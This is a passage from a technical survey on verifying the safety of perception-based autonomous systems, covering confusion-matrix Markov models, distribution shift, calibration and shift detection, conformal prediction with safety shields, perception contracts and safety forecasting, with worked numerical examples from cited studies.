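In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) combine this kind of memory with separate parameters for each combination of conditions. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public data set of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, with objects labelled twice a second. They divided the area around the car into 30° sectors and 10 m distance bands, and used four levels of visibility. Each combination has seven parameters: two for the chance of detection, depending on whether the software detected the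 object in the previous step, and five for position errors. Out to 50 m, there are 240 combinations and 1,680 parameters.

Many combinations have little data, so Piazzoni and colleagues smooth each estimate towards those of neighbouring areas. An area with no data gets its neighbours' average. Smoothing makes the model usable but gives single estimates without intervals, and the model leaves out false alarms. In 500 simulated runs per scenario, a car using only the camera model came within 1 m of a crossing pedestrian 99.2% of the time, while cars using lidar never did. This was mainly due to error in the pedestrian's estimated position, not missed detections, so the result provides little evidence about clustering.

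A hidden-state model infers conditions from the pattern of errors, so nobody has to label the conditions. For example, it might switch between a "good" state with few misses and a "bad" state with many. This can reproduce long runs of misses, but the sequences used to fit the model must include enough bad periods to estimate how often they begin and end.

If nobody knows how common dark obstacles are, the analysis can use an MDP in which the condition is set to the worst case at the start of each encounter. The probability of five misses in a row is then 0.81⁵, or 35%, the value for dark obstacles alone. Setting the condition again at every step would also cover changing conditions, but it could combine the worst moments of several conditions in ways that never happen in reality.

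Testing the complete system over whole runs accounts for any clustering within a run, without a model of it. The sample size is then the number of runs, not frames, so showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 independent runs without a failure instead of 299 error-free inputs. Cleaveland and colleagues tested braking this way in 500 runs, but the obstacle was always the same car, so more of the same runs could not show whether the detector persistently misses some other kind of car.

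## What happens to the guarantee when conditions change?

A car that passes 299 braking tests on dry roads may still fail on ice. Every figure so far, whether a point estimate, an interval or the result of whole-run tests, describes the conditions the data came from. A distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the operating conditions. How much of the safety analysis still holds after a shift depends on what has changed.

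### Which changes leave the table intact?

If only the class frequencies change, the confusion probabilities stay the same, as they did for the detector whose hazards became rarer. Suppose the warehouse gets busier, and collision courses make up 50% of encounters instead of 25%. The network still misses 4.76% of them. But the share of collision courses is also a parameter of the Markov chain, so the collision probability per waypoint in the corrected chain rises from 1.3% to 3.4%. The modeler can keep the table but has to update the chain and run the model checker again.

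A change in the images is more serious because it can change the confusion probabilities, for example when fog or a new camera makes some images of a class harder to classify. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) lists three common categories of shift besides a change in class frequencies. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the right answer for each input, concept drift changes the right answers, and semantic shift introduces new kinds of object.

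| What changes | Example | Do the confusion probabilities still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies | The warehouse gets busier | Yes |
| Inputs within a class (covariate shift) | Fog, snow, a dirty lens | Usually not |
| Right answers (concept drift) | Other agents start braking for the robot, so the same readings no longer mean a collision | No |
| Kinds of object (semantic shift) | Electric scooters appear that were absent from the training data | Usually not |

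Several of these often happen together. At night, a car may meet fewer pedestrians, and the camera also sees them less clearly.

### A shift that breaks the robot's guarantee

Fan and Lin give an example in which the robot's network meets new conditions after some time in operation. They evaluate it on 2,500 recent inputs and put the new error rates into the same Markov chain, with the same controller:

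| | Original test data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Collision courses missed | 10 of 210 (4.8%) | 1,200 of 1,300 (92.3%) |
| False alarms | 290 of 2,290 (12.7%) | 200 of 1,200 (16.7%) |
| Accuracy | 88% | 44% |
| Computed safety | 93.51% | 78.78% |
| Expected time per step | 11.86 | 11.28 |

The counts are round, so they are probably illustrative rather than measured, but the arithmetic is sound. In the corrected chain, safety falls from 98.7% to 79.1%. The expected time gets slightly shorter because a robot that overlooks other agents waits less often, so monitoring only the robot's speed would not reveal the drop in safety.

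No interval from the original sample could have accounted for this drop, because such intervals only cover variation between samples taken under the same conditions. The 95% interval for the miss rate put the published chain's safety between 92.7% and 94.0%, and the new figure is about 14 percentage points below that range. A larger original sample would have narrowed the interval without accounting for the change in conditions.

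The class frequencies changed too. Collision courses made up 8.4% of the original inputs and 52% of the recent ones, but Fan and Lin's chain still puts them at 25% of encounters. If the recent inputs are a fair sample of encounters, using 52% instead would lower the published chain's safety to about 57%.

### Repairing the network during operation

Fan and Lin's remedy is to keep measuring the network and replace both it and the controller when necessary. The loop works as follows:

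1. A monitor compares the network's outputs with the true classes and stores the inputs that it got wrong. Every 1,250 steps, it computes the accuracy over the latest 1,000 inputs.
2. Repair starts if accuracy is below 90%, or if the robot violates its safety or time requirement.
3. The system retrains the network on a mixture of older data and the stored errors. If the new network's accuracy on a similar test mixture is below 80%, the robot keeps the old one.
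4. Otherwise, the system measures a new confusion matrix and puts it into the Markov chain. PRISM then evaluates a grid of possible controllers, and the system picks the safest one that meets the time limit.

The robot carries two copies of the software, so one can classify inputs while the other carries out the repair. They then swap roles.

To test the loop, Fan and Lin trained the first network only on inputs from a tiny region around one point, then simulated about 150,000 steps of movement. In one experiment, the inputs in operation came uniformly from the whole input space. In the other, they came from a small region that moved around at random. The averages were:

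| Inputs in operation | Method | Accuracy | Safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | With repair | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| Uniform | Without repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Uniform | Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |
| Moving region | With repair | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 |
| Moving region | Without repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 |
| Moving region | Random guessing | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 |

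Repair brought the average safety back above the required 90%. Without repair, the network was much more accurate than random guessing but less safe. Random guessing detects half of all collision courses, though it causes more false alarms and longer waits.

Accuracy is a poor trigger for repair. With the original mix of inputs, a network with a false-alarm rate of 5% could miss 64% of collision courses and still be 90% accurate. The network in Fan and Lin's example was only 88% accurate on its original test data, so the monitor would have reported a shift when nothing had changed. A separate limit on the miss rate would avoid both problems.

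The averages also don't show how the robot performs before a repair. If it has a 78.6% chance of avoiding a collision at each step, it will have about 270 collisions in the 1,250 steps between two checks. When the region kept moving, performance fluctuated during repair. The new confusion matrix may also be inaccurate, because a mixture of older data and recent errors is not a random sample of current conditions.

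Above all, the monitor needs the true class of every recent input. A simulator can supply this class, but in a real warehouse someone would have to work out from the other agent's later path whether that agent would have hit the robot if the robot had not waited.

### Why old calibration fails on new data

A shift can also make the network's confidences unreliable, which matters if the system uses a confidence threshold or estimates its error rates without labels. In fog, accuracy might fall from 95% to 60% while average confidence falls only from 95% to 85%. A temperature fitted in clear weather does not correct this, and finding a better one requires labelled images taken in fog. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that a temperature tuned on labelled data from the old conditions often fails to transfer for this reason.

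This problem has been well known since a large study by Ovadia and colleagues in 2019. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises the study as finding that recalibration after training was insufficient under distribution shift, while ensembles stayed calibrated.

Recent measurements show that large pretrained networks still have this problem. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial photos. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, trained for each task, uses those numbers to classify the image. On clean images, the average accuracy was 84% and the expected calibration error was below 0.04. When they added artificial cloud at the middle of five severity levels, average accuracy fell to 34%, and the calibration error exceeded 0.2 for every encoder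 but one. At the highest level, average accuracy was 15% and the calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Sensor noise did more damage than cloud, and motion blur did much less.

Almost all the encoders became overconfident on cloudy images. Temperature scaling, which Lehmann and colleagues fitted on 400 clean images per dataset, could not counteract this. Rejecting the outputs with the lowest confidence could not either, because many wrong outputs had high confidence. In a system like DeepDECS, such errors would pass the confidence check, and the error rates measured for inputs that pass would no longer apply. The encoder with the best calibration on clean images was not a safe choice either, because the calibration rankings on clean and cloudy images were almost unrelated.

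By contrast, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer pretrained networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, a large collection of web photos. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. When the researchers corrupted the photos, accuracy fell faster than confidence, as usual. This partly offset the underconfidence, so the calibration error fell.

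Recalibrating an underconfident network on the original photos removes its margin against overconfidence. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%, and temperature scaling raises the confidence to 86%. If corruption lowers the accuracy to 60%, the original confidence might fall to 62% and the scaled confidence to 72%. The recalibrated network would then be overconfident by 12 percentage points, compared with 2 for the original. Temperature scaling had this effect on EVA, raising its calibration error by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

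The advantage of the newer networks did not carry over to medical images. After Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photos of skin lesions, calibration got worse as corruption lowered accuracy. They attribute the robustness on web photos to pretraining on vast amounts of similar data, so it may not extend to a warehouse robot or a car with an unusual sensor. Even where calibration improved under shift, accuracy fell, so the original confusion matrix was still out of date.

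Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks for eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single networks, adding some unrelated images (photos of textures) to the calibration data helped most. Plain temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a method designed for shifts, but it often made calibration worse under familiar conditions.

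Roschewitz and colleagues also found that ensembles improved calibration under shift, while Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles could not counteract the shift. The way each group built its ensemble may explain the difference. Lehmann and colleagues combined five final layers on top of the same encoder, so all five received the same distorted numbers from it. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three complete networks, which can fail in different ways.

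### Does the old model still cover the new environment?

Fan and Lin replace the table after a shift. Peper and colleagues instead estimate whether the original model still covers the new conditions. They first build an interval MDP for the original environment. To do this, they divide the possible states into tiles, collect the network's estimates in each tile, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate. They use the known controller and dynamics to calculate which tiles the system could reach next. A model checker then computes the worst-case probability of meeting the requirement.

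The last step uses labelled data from the new environment. For each tile, Peper and colleagues start with a prior that treats all error probabilities as equally likely, and update it with the new counts. They then draw many sets of error probabilities from the posterior and record how often every probability in a set lies within its original interval.

The robot's miss rate shows how this works. Its original interval was 2.3% to 8.6%. Different results in a new warehouse would give these probabilities that the new miss rate lies within it:

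| New test result | Probability of fitting the interval |
|---|---|
| 5 misses in 100 collision courses | 85% |
| 1 miss in 20 | 47% |
| 92 misses in 100 | Practically 0 |
| 0 misses in 1,000 | Practically 0 |

The second result has the same observed miss rate as the first, but 20 inputs are too few to support a firm conclusion. The last result has a probability of zero because the network now performs better than the interval allows. A low probability can therefore mean danger, too little data or an improvement, and someone has to check the counts to tell which.

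The method produces three probabilities with quite different meanings:

- **1 − α is about the original data.** At least this share of the models built from such data should contain the original system.
- **1 − β is about runs of the system.** Every system that fits the model meets the requirement in at least this share of its runs.
- **1 − γ is about the new environment.** It is the degree of belief, given the prior and the new data, that the system in that environment fits the model.

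Together, β and γ give a nested guarantee: with probability at least 1 − γ, at least a fraction 1 − β of the system's runs in the new environment will be safe. If 1 − γ is 0.78 and 1 − β is 0.69, there is at least a 78% probability that at least 69% of runs will be safe. There is no guarantee for the remaining 22% of cases, so without further information, the overall probability of a safe run is only guaranteed to be at least 0.78 × 0.69 ≈ 54%.

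This guarantee requires the whole new system to fit the model. The method forms a separate belief about each tile, so the probability that the whole system fits is the product of the tile probabilities. With hundreds of tiles, this product can be close to zero even if nothing has changed. In their experiments, Peper and colleagues instead report the median tile probability, because the lowest one depends too much on tiles with little data. The median is a useful indicator of change, but it cannot replace 1 − γ in the theorem.

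The first probability has a similar weakness. The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within each tile but not among the tiles, so the probability of 1 − α applies only to one tile at a time. The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred in the data, so it leaves out errors that the data did not contain.

#### The waypoint and mountain-car experiments

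In the first experiment, a simulated agent had to come within 2 units of a waypoint in at most 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers beyond the waypoint. The agent received its own true position but only noisy estimates of the waypoint's. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, the verified probability of success ranged from 0.69 for the farthest starting point to 0.84 for the nearest.

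They then collected 1,000 runs in each of several environments, some with a constant error added to the estimates:

| Added error | Successful runs | Median probability of fit |
|---|---|---|
| None (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The method separated the original environment perfectly from all ten shifted ones, but this was an easy test because even the smallest added error halved the success rate. Peper and colleagues left out errors between 0 and 2.45, where a developer would most need the method, because they could not clearly classify those environments as inside or outside the model.

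The results also depend on the model's design. A smaller α widens the intervals, which lowers the verified safety but makes a new environment more likely to fit within them. Tile size matters even more. In a separate comparison, shrinking the tiles from 1.0 to 0.75 units raised the verified success probability from 0.036 to 0.695, although the system had not changed.

The second experiment used a real vision network. In the mountain-car problem, a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. The network estimated the car's position from noisy images, while the controller received the exact speed. With 1,008 tiles and 100 images per tile, the verified probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 0.9991. This figure is for two starting points close to the goal, with the car already at or near its top speed, so it is weak evidence of how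 the system handles the difficult part of the task. Peper and colleagues checked the model's fit only at the original noise level, so the experiment demonstrates verification with a vision network but does not show that the method can detect a shift.

### Detecting a loss of calibration

Peper and colleagues' method compares two fixed data sets. A control chart, a tool from industrial quality control, checks each new result as it arrives. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, designed one for two-class networks. It compares each stated probability p with an altered version:

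g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

This raises the odds to the power γ and multiplies them by δ (here γ has nothing to do with Peper and colleagues' 1 − γ). Setting γ to 1/2 has the same effect as a temperature of 2. The user chooses δ and γ to describe the kind of miscalibration that the chart should detect. After each outcome, the chart adds the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome was under g(p) than under p, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

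S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

Suppose the robot's network gives a collision course a probability of 5%, and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise that probability to 9.5%. If the input is a collision course, the chart's total rises by ln(0.095/0.05) = 0.64, and otherwise it falls by 0.05. One collision course is weak evidence that the odds have changed, but several close together push the total over the limit. Franck and colleagues set this limit by simulation so that the chance of a false signal is the same at every step.

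In the simulations, charts using calibrated probabilities gave a false signal after 205 to 234 steps on average, close to the intended 200. When the probabilities were wrong, for example because the odds of the event had been doubled, the charts signalled after 14 to 43 steps on average.

Franck and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals without showing it any aeroplanes or birds. After recalibration, the chart for detecting overconfidence gave no signal during 3,500 familiar images. From image 3,501, half the images showed aeroplanes or birds, and the chart signalled at image 3,533. The researchers also ran three charts for other kinds of miscalibration, and two of the four charts did not detect the change. A developer who doesn't know what will go wrong should therefore run several charts, although this increases the number of false signals.

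For a Markov model, a calibration chart can signal too often or too rarely. It signals when class frequencies change, even though the table still holds. In fog, a network's confidence might fall exactly in step with its accuracy, and the chart would not signal even as the miss rate rose. The same technique can monitor the miss rate directly if one counts only collision courses and sets p to the measured 4.76%. Both uses require the true class of each input.

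### What can one detect without labels?

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses the problem of late or incomplete labels. In that situation, unlabelled inputs can still reveal a change, but many changes are harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of an input that is pure noise. A statistical test will detect a shift in it, although the model's performance should stay the same.

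Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only harmful changes. Their method, D3M, replaces the network's last layer with a probability distribution over possible last layers and draws many alternative predictions from it. It records the highest rate at which any alternative disagrees with the main network, first on familiar data and then in operation. D3M raises an alarm if the rate in operation is higher than almost all the rates on familiar data. The idea is that the alternatives will rarely disagree on predictions that the training data firmly determined, while other predictions may be unreliable.

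They compared D3M with seven other methods on three shifts known to lower accuracy, allowing false alarms 10% of the time. The table shows how often four of the methods detected the shift from 10 and from 50 unlabelled inputs:

| Method | Heart patients at other hospitals | Newly collected photos | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |
| Detectron | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
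| Deep ensemble | 13%, 64% | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% |
| Black-box shift detection | 13%, 46% | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% |

Detectron did better than D3M in several cases, but it requires the original training data and fine-tuning of networks during operation. D3M requires neither, although its results on the heart data varied widely between repetitions. On a hospital data set where the patient population changed over the years but accuracy barely changed, D3M raised few false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones holds only under certain assumptions about the shift.

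An alarm also does not supply the new error rates that a Markov model needs. In Fan and Lin's example, the share of "on collision course" outputs fell from 19.6% to 12% even though collision courses had risen to 52% of inputs, because the network was missing nearly all of them. The fall is easy to detect without labels, but an analyst who assumed that only the class frequencies had changed would conclude that collision courses had almost disappeared, since at the old error rates false alarms alone would account for 12.7% of outputs. Labelling 20 collision courses would expose the mistake, because the network would miss about one of them at the old miss rate and about 18 at the new one.

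## Can a safety analysis do without confusion probabilities?

A confusion matrix needs new labels after the data distribution shifts, and the Markov chain built from it usually treats errors as independent. Some methods try to avoid the matrix. Prediction sets replace the network's single output with a list of possible classes. Perception contracts state which errors a system can tolerate and still be provably safe. Safety forecasts estimate from recent images whether the whole system will be safe, without measuring perception errors.

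### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a prediction set, a set of classes that contains the true class with a chosen probability. If a network distinguishes "pedestrian", "car" and "empty road", and the chosen probability is 90%, the allowed error α is 10%.

1. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training, here 19.
2. Give each image a score, which is one minus the probability that the network gave to its true class. If the network gave a real pedestrian a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3.
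3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th score is 0.75.
4. For each new image, include every class that would have a score of at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 0.25.

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "empty road", 0.30 to "pedestrian" and 0.10 to "car" for a new image, the set contains "empty road" and "pedestrian". If it assigns 0.95 to "empty road", the set contains only that class.

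The method works because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among the old scores and itself, so it is among the lowest 18 with a probability of at least 18/20. The network does not have to be calibrated, since a poor network produces larger sets. But the old and new images must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 images is equally likely, and this no longer holds if fog appears only after calibration.

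The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets. With 19 images, about one calibration set in 20 gives coverage below 77%. With larger calibration sets, coverage stays closer to 90%.

#### Coverage of a rare hazard

The 90% is also an average over the classes. In Fan and Lin's test data, 8.4% of the inputs are collision courses. Sets that always contained "clear" and never "on collision course" would be right for the other 91.6%, which meets the 90% target, but they would miss every collision course.

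The usual remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each class, using only calibration inputs of that class. At least 90% of collision courses then get a set that includes "on collision course". One can do the same for each state of a Markov model. This requires more data on rare classes, because the rank in step 3 cannot exceed n. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 calibration examples of every class, and 99.5% requires at least 199.

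Coverage per class also involves a form of confusion probability, because the probability that the prediction set omits "on collision course" when the robot is on one is a miss rate.

### Acting safely for every class in the set

A shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combine a shield with prediction sets. They first assume perfect perception. For each state and action, PRISM computes the probability of failure within the next five steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this probability does not exceed a limit λ.

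In operation, the true state is unknown, so the shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the prediction set. For example, if the set contains "empty road" and "pedestrian", a car may brake but not accelerate. Sometimes no action is allowed in every state, which Scarbro and colleagues call being stuck. An aircraft at the left edge of a taxiway may have to turn right, and one at the right edge may have to turn left, so the shield may allow no action if the set contains both positions.

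They prove that under perfect perception, an agent that starts safe and never gets stuck fails within n′ steps with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

This bound weakens quickly. With λ = 0.1, the strictest limit tested, the upper bound on the probability of becoming unsafe is 96% after 30 steps. To guarantee a 90% probability of staying safe for 30 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0035.

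They leave the proof for imperfect perception to future work. It is difficult because the shield changes which states the agent visits. They collected the calibration images by placing a simulated robot at random on a taxiway, so the images are not exchangeable with those from shielded operation. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but have not tested whether this solves the problem.

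Scarbro and colleagues therefore go back to a confusion matrix to find out how safe the shielded system is, but this one relates true states to prediction sets. TaxiNet's 15 combinations of position and heading allow as many as 32,767 non-empty sets. The team set aside 15% of its 5,500 images for testing, about 55 per state. Many sets that could occur in operation would never appear in so few images.

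They compared the shield with one that trusts the network's single best estimate. Using prediction sets generally reduced the probability of failure, and higher coverage reduced it further but left the robot stuck more often. Compared with the simpler shield, the robot was more likely to finish its run at 95% coverage, but less likely at 99% or 99.5% because it got stuck so often. Part of the reduction in failures also comes from the robot getting stuck, since the model ends the run when that happens. A real aircraft would then need a safe response, such as stopping, which the model does not include.

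### Error bounds for a whole run

If a network estimates a number, such as a distance, conformal prediction gives a range instead of a set of classes. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) is an early application to driving. A deep ensemble estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and 10,000 calibration samples determine how far to widen the ensemble's own uncertainty range. The controller then chooses accelerations that are safe for every distance in the range. This guarantees safety over the next three seconds with probability at least 1 − 2α, if the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. The factor of two arises because the controller needs two distance estimates to calculate the relative speed. The guarantee does not extend to a whole drive, which contains many such three-second periods.

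Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, instead treat each complete run as one data point:

1. They divide the possible states into M regions.
2. For each calibration run, they record the largest perception error in each region.
3. They apply conformal prediction to these largest errors, with an allowed error of α/M per region. By the union bound, all errors in a new run stay within their regions' bounds with a probability of at least 1 − α.
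4. They compute every state that the system could reach if its errors stay within the bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, a run is safe with a probability of at least 1 − α.

Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method uses only the largest one. Misjudging ten frames in a row affects the result no more than misjudging a single frame equally badly. This is a major advantage over a Markov chain that multiplies error probabilities.

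They tested the method on the mountain-car problem with 95% confidence, adding a blur to the images that was absent from the network's training data but present in the calibration data. The car's position can vary by 1.8 units, and the table shows the widest range of possible positions at any of 90 steps:

| Error bounds | Widest range |
|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 |
| One bound per time step | 0.225 |
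| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |

A single bound has to allow for the worst region everywhere, which makes the result almost useless. The advantage of region-based bounds over bounds per time step is smaller than it appears in the table. When Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) used more runs to tune the bounds per time step in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, the widest range from those bounds fell to 0.177. The region-based bounds held from start to finish in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, close to the intended 95%. Computing them took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the best bounds per time step.

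Geng and colleagues also verified a small racing car that uses laser measurements to take a corner. Using the region-based bounds, they showed that it stays about 21 cm from the walls. With the bounds per time step, they showed about 20 cm, so the choice of bounds made little practical difference for this car.

The number of calibration runs limits the achievable confidence. With 1,500 runs and seven regions, the bounds become infinite if α is below about 0.5%, so no guarantee above 99.5% is possible. The method also requires a known model of the system's movement, and the calibration runs must use the same controller because a different one would take the car through different states. Waite and colleagues leave the case of a different controller to future work.

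### Perception contracts

Conformal methods start from the network's errors and ask whether the system can tolerate them. One can also start from the system and work out which errors are harmless. A perception contract, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it, gives a set of acceptable estimates for every true state. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Correctness:** if every estimate is acceptable, the system never leaves a given safe region.
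- **Conformance:** under the chosen operating conditions, the network's estimates are always acceptable.

Suppose a car must stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane. At each step, the controller moves it back by half its estimated distance from the centre. If x is the true position and x̂ the estimate, the next position is x − 0.5x̂. It lies between −1 and 1 exactly when

2x − 2 ≤ x̂ ≤ 2x + 2.

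Under the contract, the network can be wrong by up to 2 m in either direction when the car is at the centre. If the car is 1 m to the right, the estimate must be between 0 and 4 m to the right. A proof that uses no probabilities shows that if every estimate meets the contract, the car stays in its lane for any number of steps, however the errors depend on each other.

Program analysis can prove correctness, but conformance can only be tested on labelled data, because nobody can list all the images the camera might take. Even if tests showed a violation rate below 0.001 per image, a car that takes ten images per second could violate the contract about once every 100 seconds. Testing whole runs and putting an upper limit on the share that contain a violation is therefore better.

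The test reduces the confusion matrix to a single violation rate and ignores harmless errors, but in some systems few errors are harmless. The warehouse robot can tolerate any false alarm, because waiting is safe, but it cannot tolerate a miss. Fan and Lin's network misses some collision courses, so it violates the contract and the proof gives no guarantee. A Markov chain can still compute how often those misses lead to a collision.

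In practice, researchers construct contracts from data. Earlier work did this for lane keeping and automated landing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that refines a contract using both the data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft landing on a runway (6 state variables) and a drone flying through a series of gates (12 state variables). The algorithm identifies states and environmental conditions in which the aircraft can land safely, and can also find conditions that may make landing unsafe, such as a low sun. Knowing the unsafe conditions is more useful to an operator than an average error rate, because the operator can avoid landing in them.

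A contract specifies which estimates are acceptable for a known state, but in operation the controller knows only the estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore maps each estimate to a set of possible errors, which the controller can allow for. In the lane example, an estimate of 2 m to the right is acceptable only if the car is between 0 and 2 m to the right. Since the lane ends 1 m from the centre, the car must be between the centre and the right edge.

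All of this depends on the operating conditions. Peper and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that nobody had studied perception contracts in visual conditions other than those they were built for.

### Forecasting the safety of the whole system

A safety analysis can also skip perception errors and measure safety directly. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) tested Bayesian networks that steer a simulated car straight from camera images, and counted the share of runs in which the car stayed within its safety boundaries. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 runs are enough to estimate this share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. On a roundabout in various weather conditions, the estimated safety was 0.91, 0.77 and 0.58 for three ways of training the network, each within 0.05. The network with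 the lowest figure used Monte Carlo dropout. It was the only one with a perfect score in the weather it was trained in, but it failed badly in rain.

Such a figure describes a whole scenario, so it cannot be used to warn of danger at a particular moment. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use recent images to forecast the probability that the system will be safe a given number of steps later. In their most elaborate design, an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a forecaster predicts how these numbers will change, and an evaluator classifies the predicted situation as safe or unsafe. A simpler design predicts the safety probability directly from the images. Neither design needs a model of the car or its camera.

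They tested the forecasts on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. The best design for the racing car performed as follows, where the "F1 score" combines precision and recall for safe outcomes:

| Steps ahead | F1 score | Unsafe outcomes forecast as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94.6% | 18% |
| 120 | 89.4% | 27% |
| 180 | 79.0% | 36% |

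Even at 60 steps, the forecast missed almost one in five unsafe outcomes. On the physical car, a simple network that used single images had an F1 score at least as high as that of the three-part design.

#### What the calibration guarantees

Mao and colleagues recalibrate the forecasts and then bound the remaining error. They sort the forecasts into bins of equal size and draw many random samples from each bin. For each sample, they compare the average forecast with the share of cases that were actually safe. They then use conformal prediction to compute a bound c from these differences. With probability at least 95%, the difference for another sample from that bin is at most c.

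This guarantee covers the average over a group of forecasts, not single forecasts. Suppose a group has an average forecast of 0.90 and a bound of 0.09, so between 81% and 99% of its cases should be safe. If half of the cases are always safe and the other half are safe only 70% of the time, the overall share is 85%, within the range, but a car in the second half would still get a misleading forecast. The samples also all come from one fixed data set, so the proof covers further samples from that set but not new drives.

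In the tests, the bounds contained the measured errors about as often as intended or more:

| System | Errors within the bound | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 96.2% | 0.092 |
| Cart and pole | 96.1% | 0.041 |
| Physical car | 98.5% | 0.063 |

Recalibration also lowered the expected calibration error considerably. For the simple network on the racing car at 180 steps, the error fell from 0.139 to 0.009. For the physical car at 90 steps, it fell only from 0.280 to 0.075.

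Mao and colleagues adjust the evaluator during operation to cope with unfamiliar images. The adjustment makes its answers more consistent and confident across altered copies of the same image. This cut the share of unsafe situations judged safe from 53% to 7% on strongly shifted images of the racing car, but only from 22% to 17% for the cart and pole. The adjustment needs no labels, but it rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a bound computed beforehand may no longer hold.

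The forecasts also need a lot of data, including many failures. Those for the racing car used 240,000 samples for training and another 180,000 for calibration, validation and testing. For the physical car, people spent 5 to 10 hours labelling more than 10,000 images. The danger must be visible to the camera, so this method cannot forecast when an aircraft part will fail because of internal stress.

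### Comparison with a confusion matrix

| Method | Data needed | Why the result may be loose | With a new controller | Over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | Images with true classes | Wide intervals for rare errors | Run the model checker again | Needs a model of any dependence between errors |
| Prediction sets and shield | Images with true states, for calibration and for a confusion matrix of sets | Large sets block useful actions | Recalibrate if it visits different states | Proven bound weakens quickly and assumes perfect perception |
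| Error bounds for whole runs | Complete runs with true states | Every error could be as large as its bound | Collect new runs | Covers dependent errors up to a fixed length |
| Perception contract | Images or runs with true states | Allows for the worst acceptable errors | Prove a new contract | Holds indefinitely if no estimate violates it |
| Safety forecast | Many runs, including failures | Bound covers only group averages | Collect new runs and retrain | Accuracy falls with the forecast horizon |

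A confusion matrix is the easiest to reuse. As in DeepDECS, one set of error counts can serve many controllers, provided that the controllers do not change the network's error rates in each state. The whole-run method requires new runs for each controller. Contracts are in between. A new controller needs a new proof, but developers can check stored estimates against the new contract without rerunning the network if the data cover the states that the controller visits.

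For very small failure probabilities, the confusion matrix seems to need far less data than the whole-run method. With a matrix estimated from 210 examples, the earlier robot that waits for two "clear" outputs has a computed probability of 0.23% of overlooking a collision course, assuming its errors are independent. The whole-run method needs more data because its guarantee does not assume independence. With seven regions, it needs at least 6,999 calibration runs to guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.1%.
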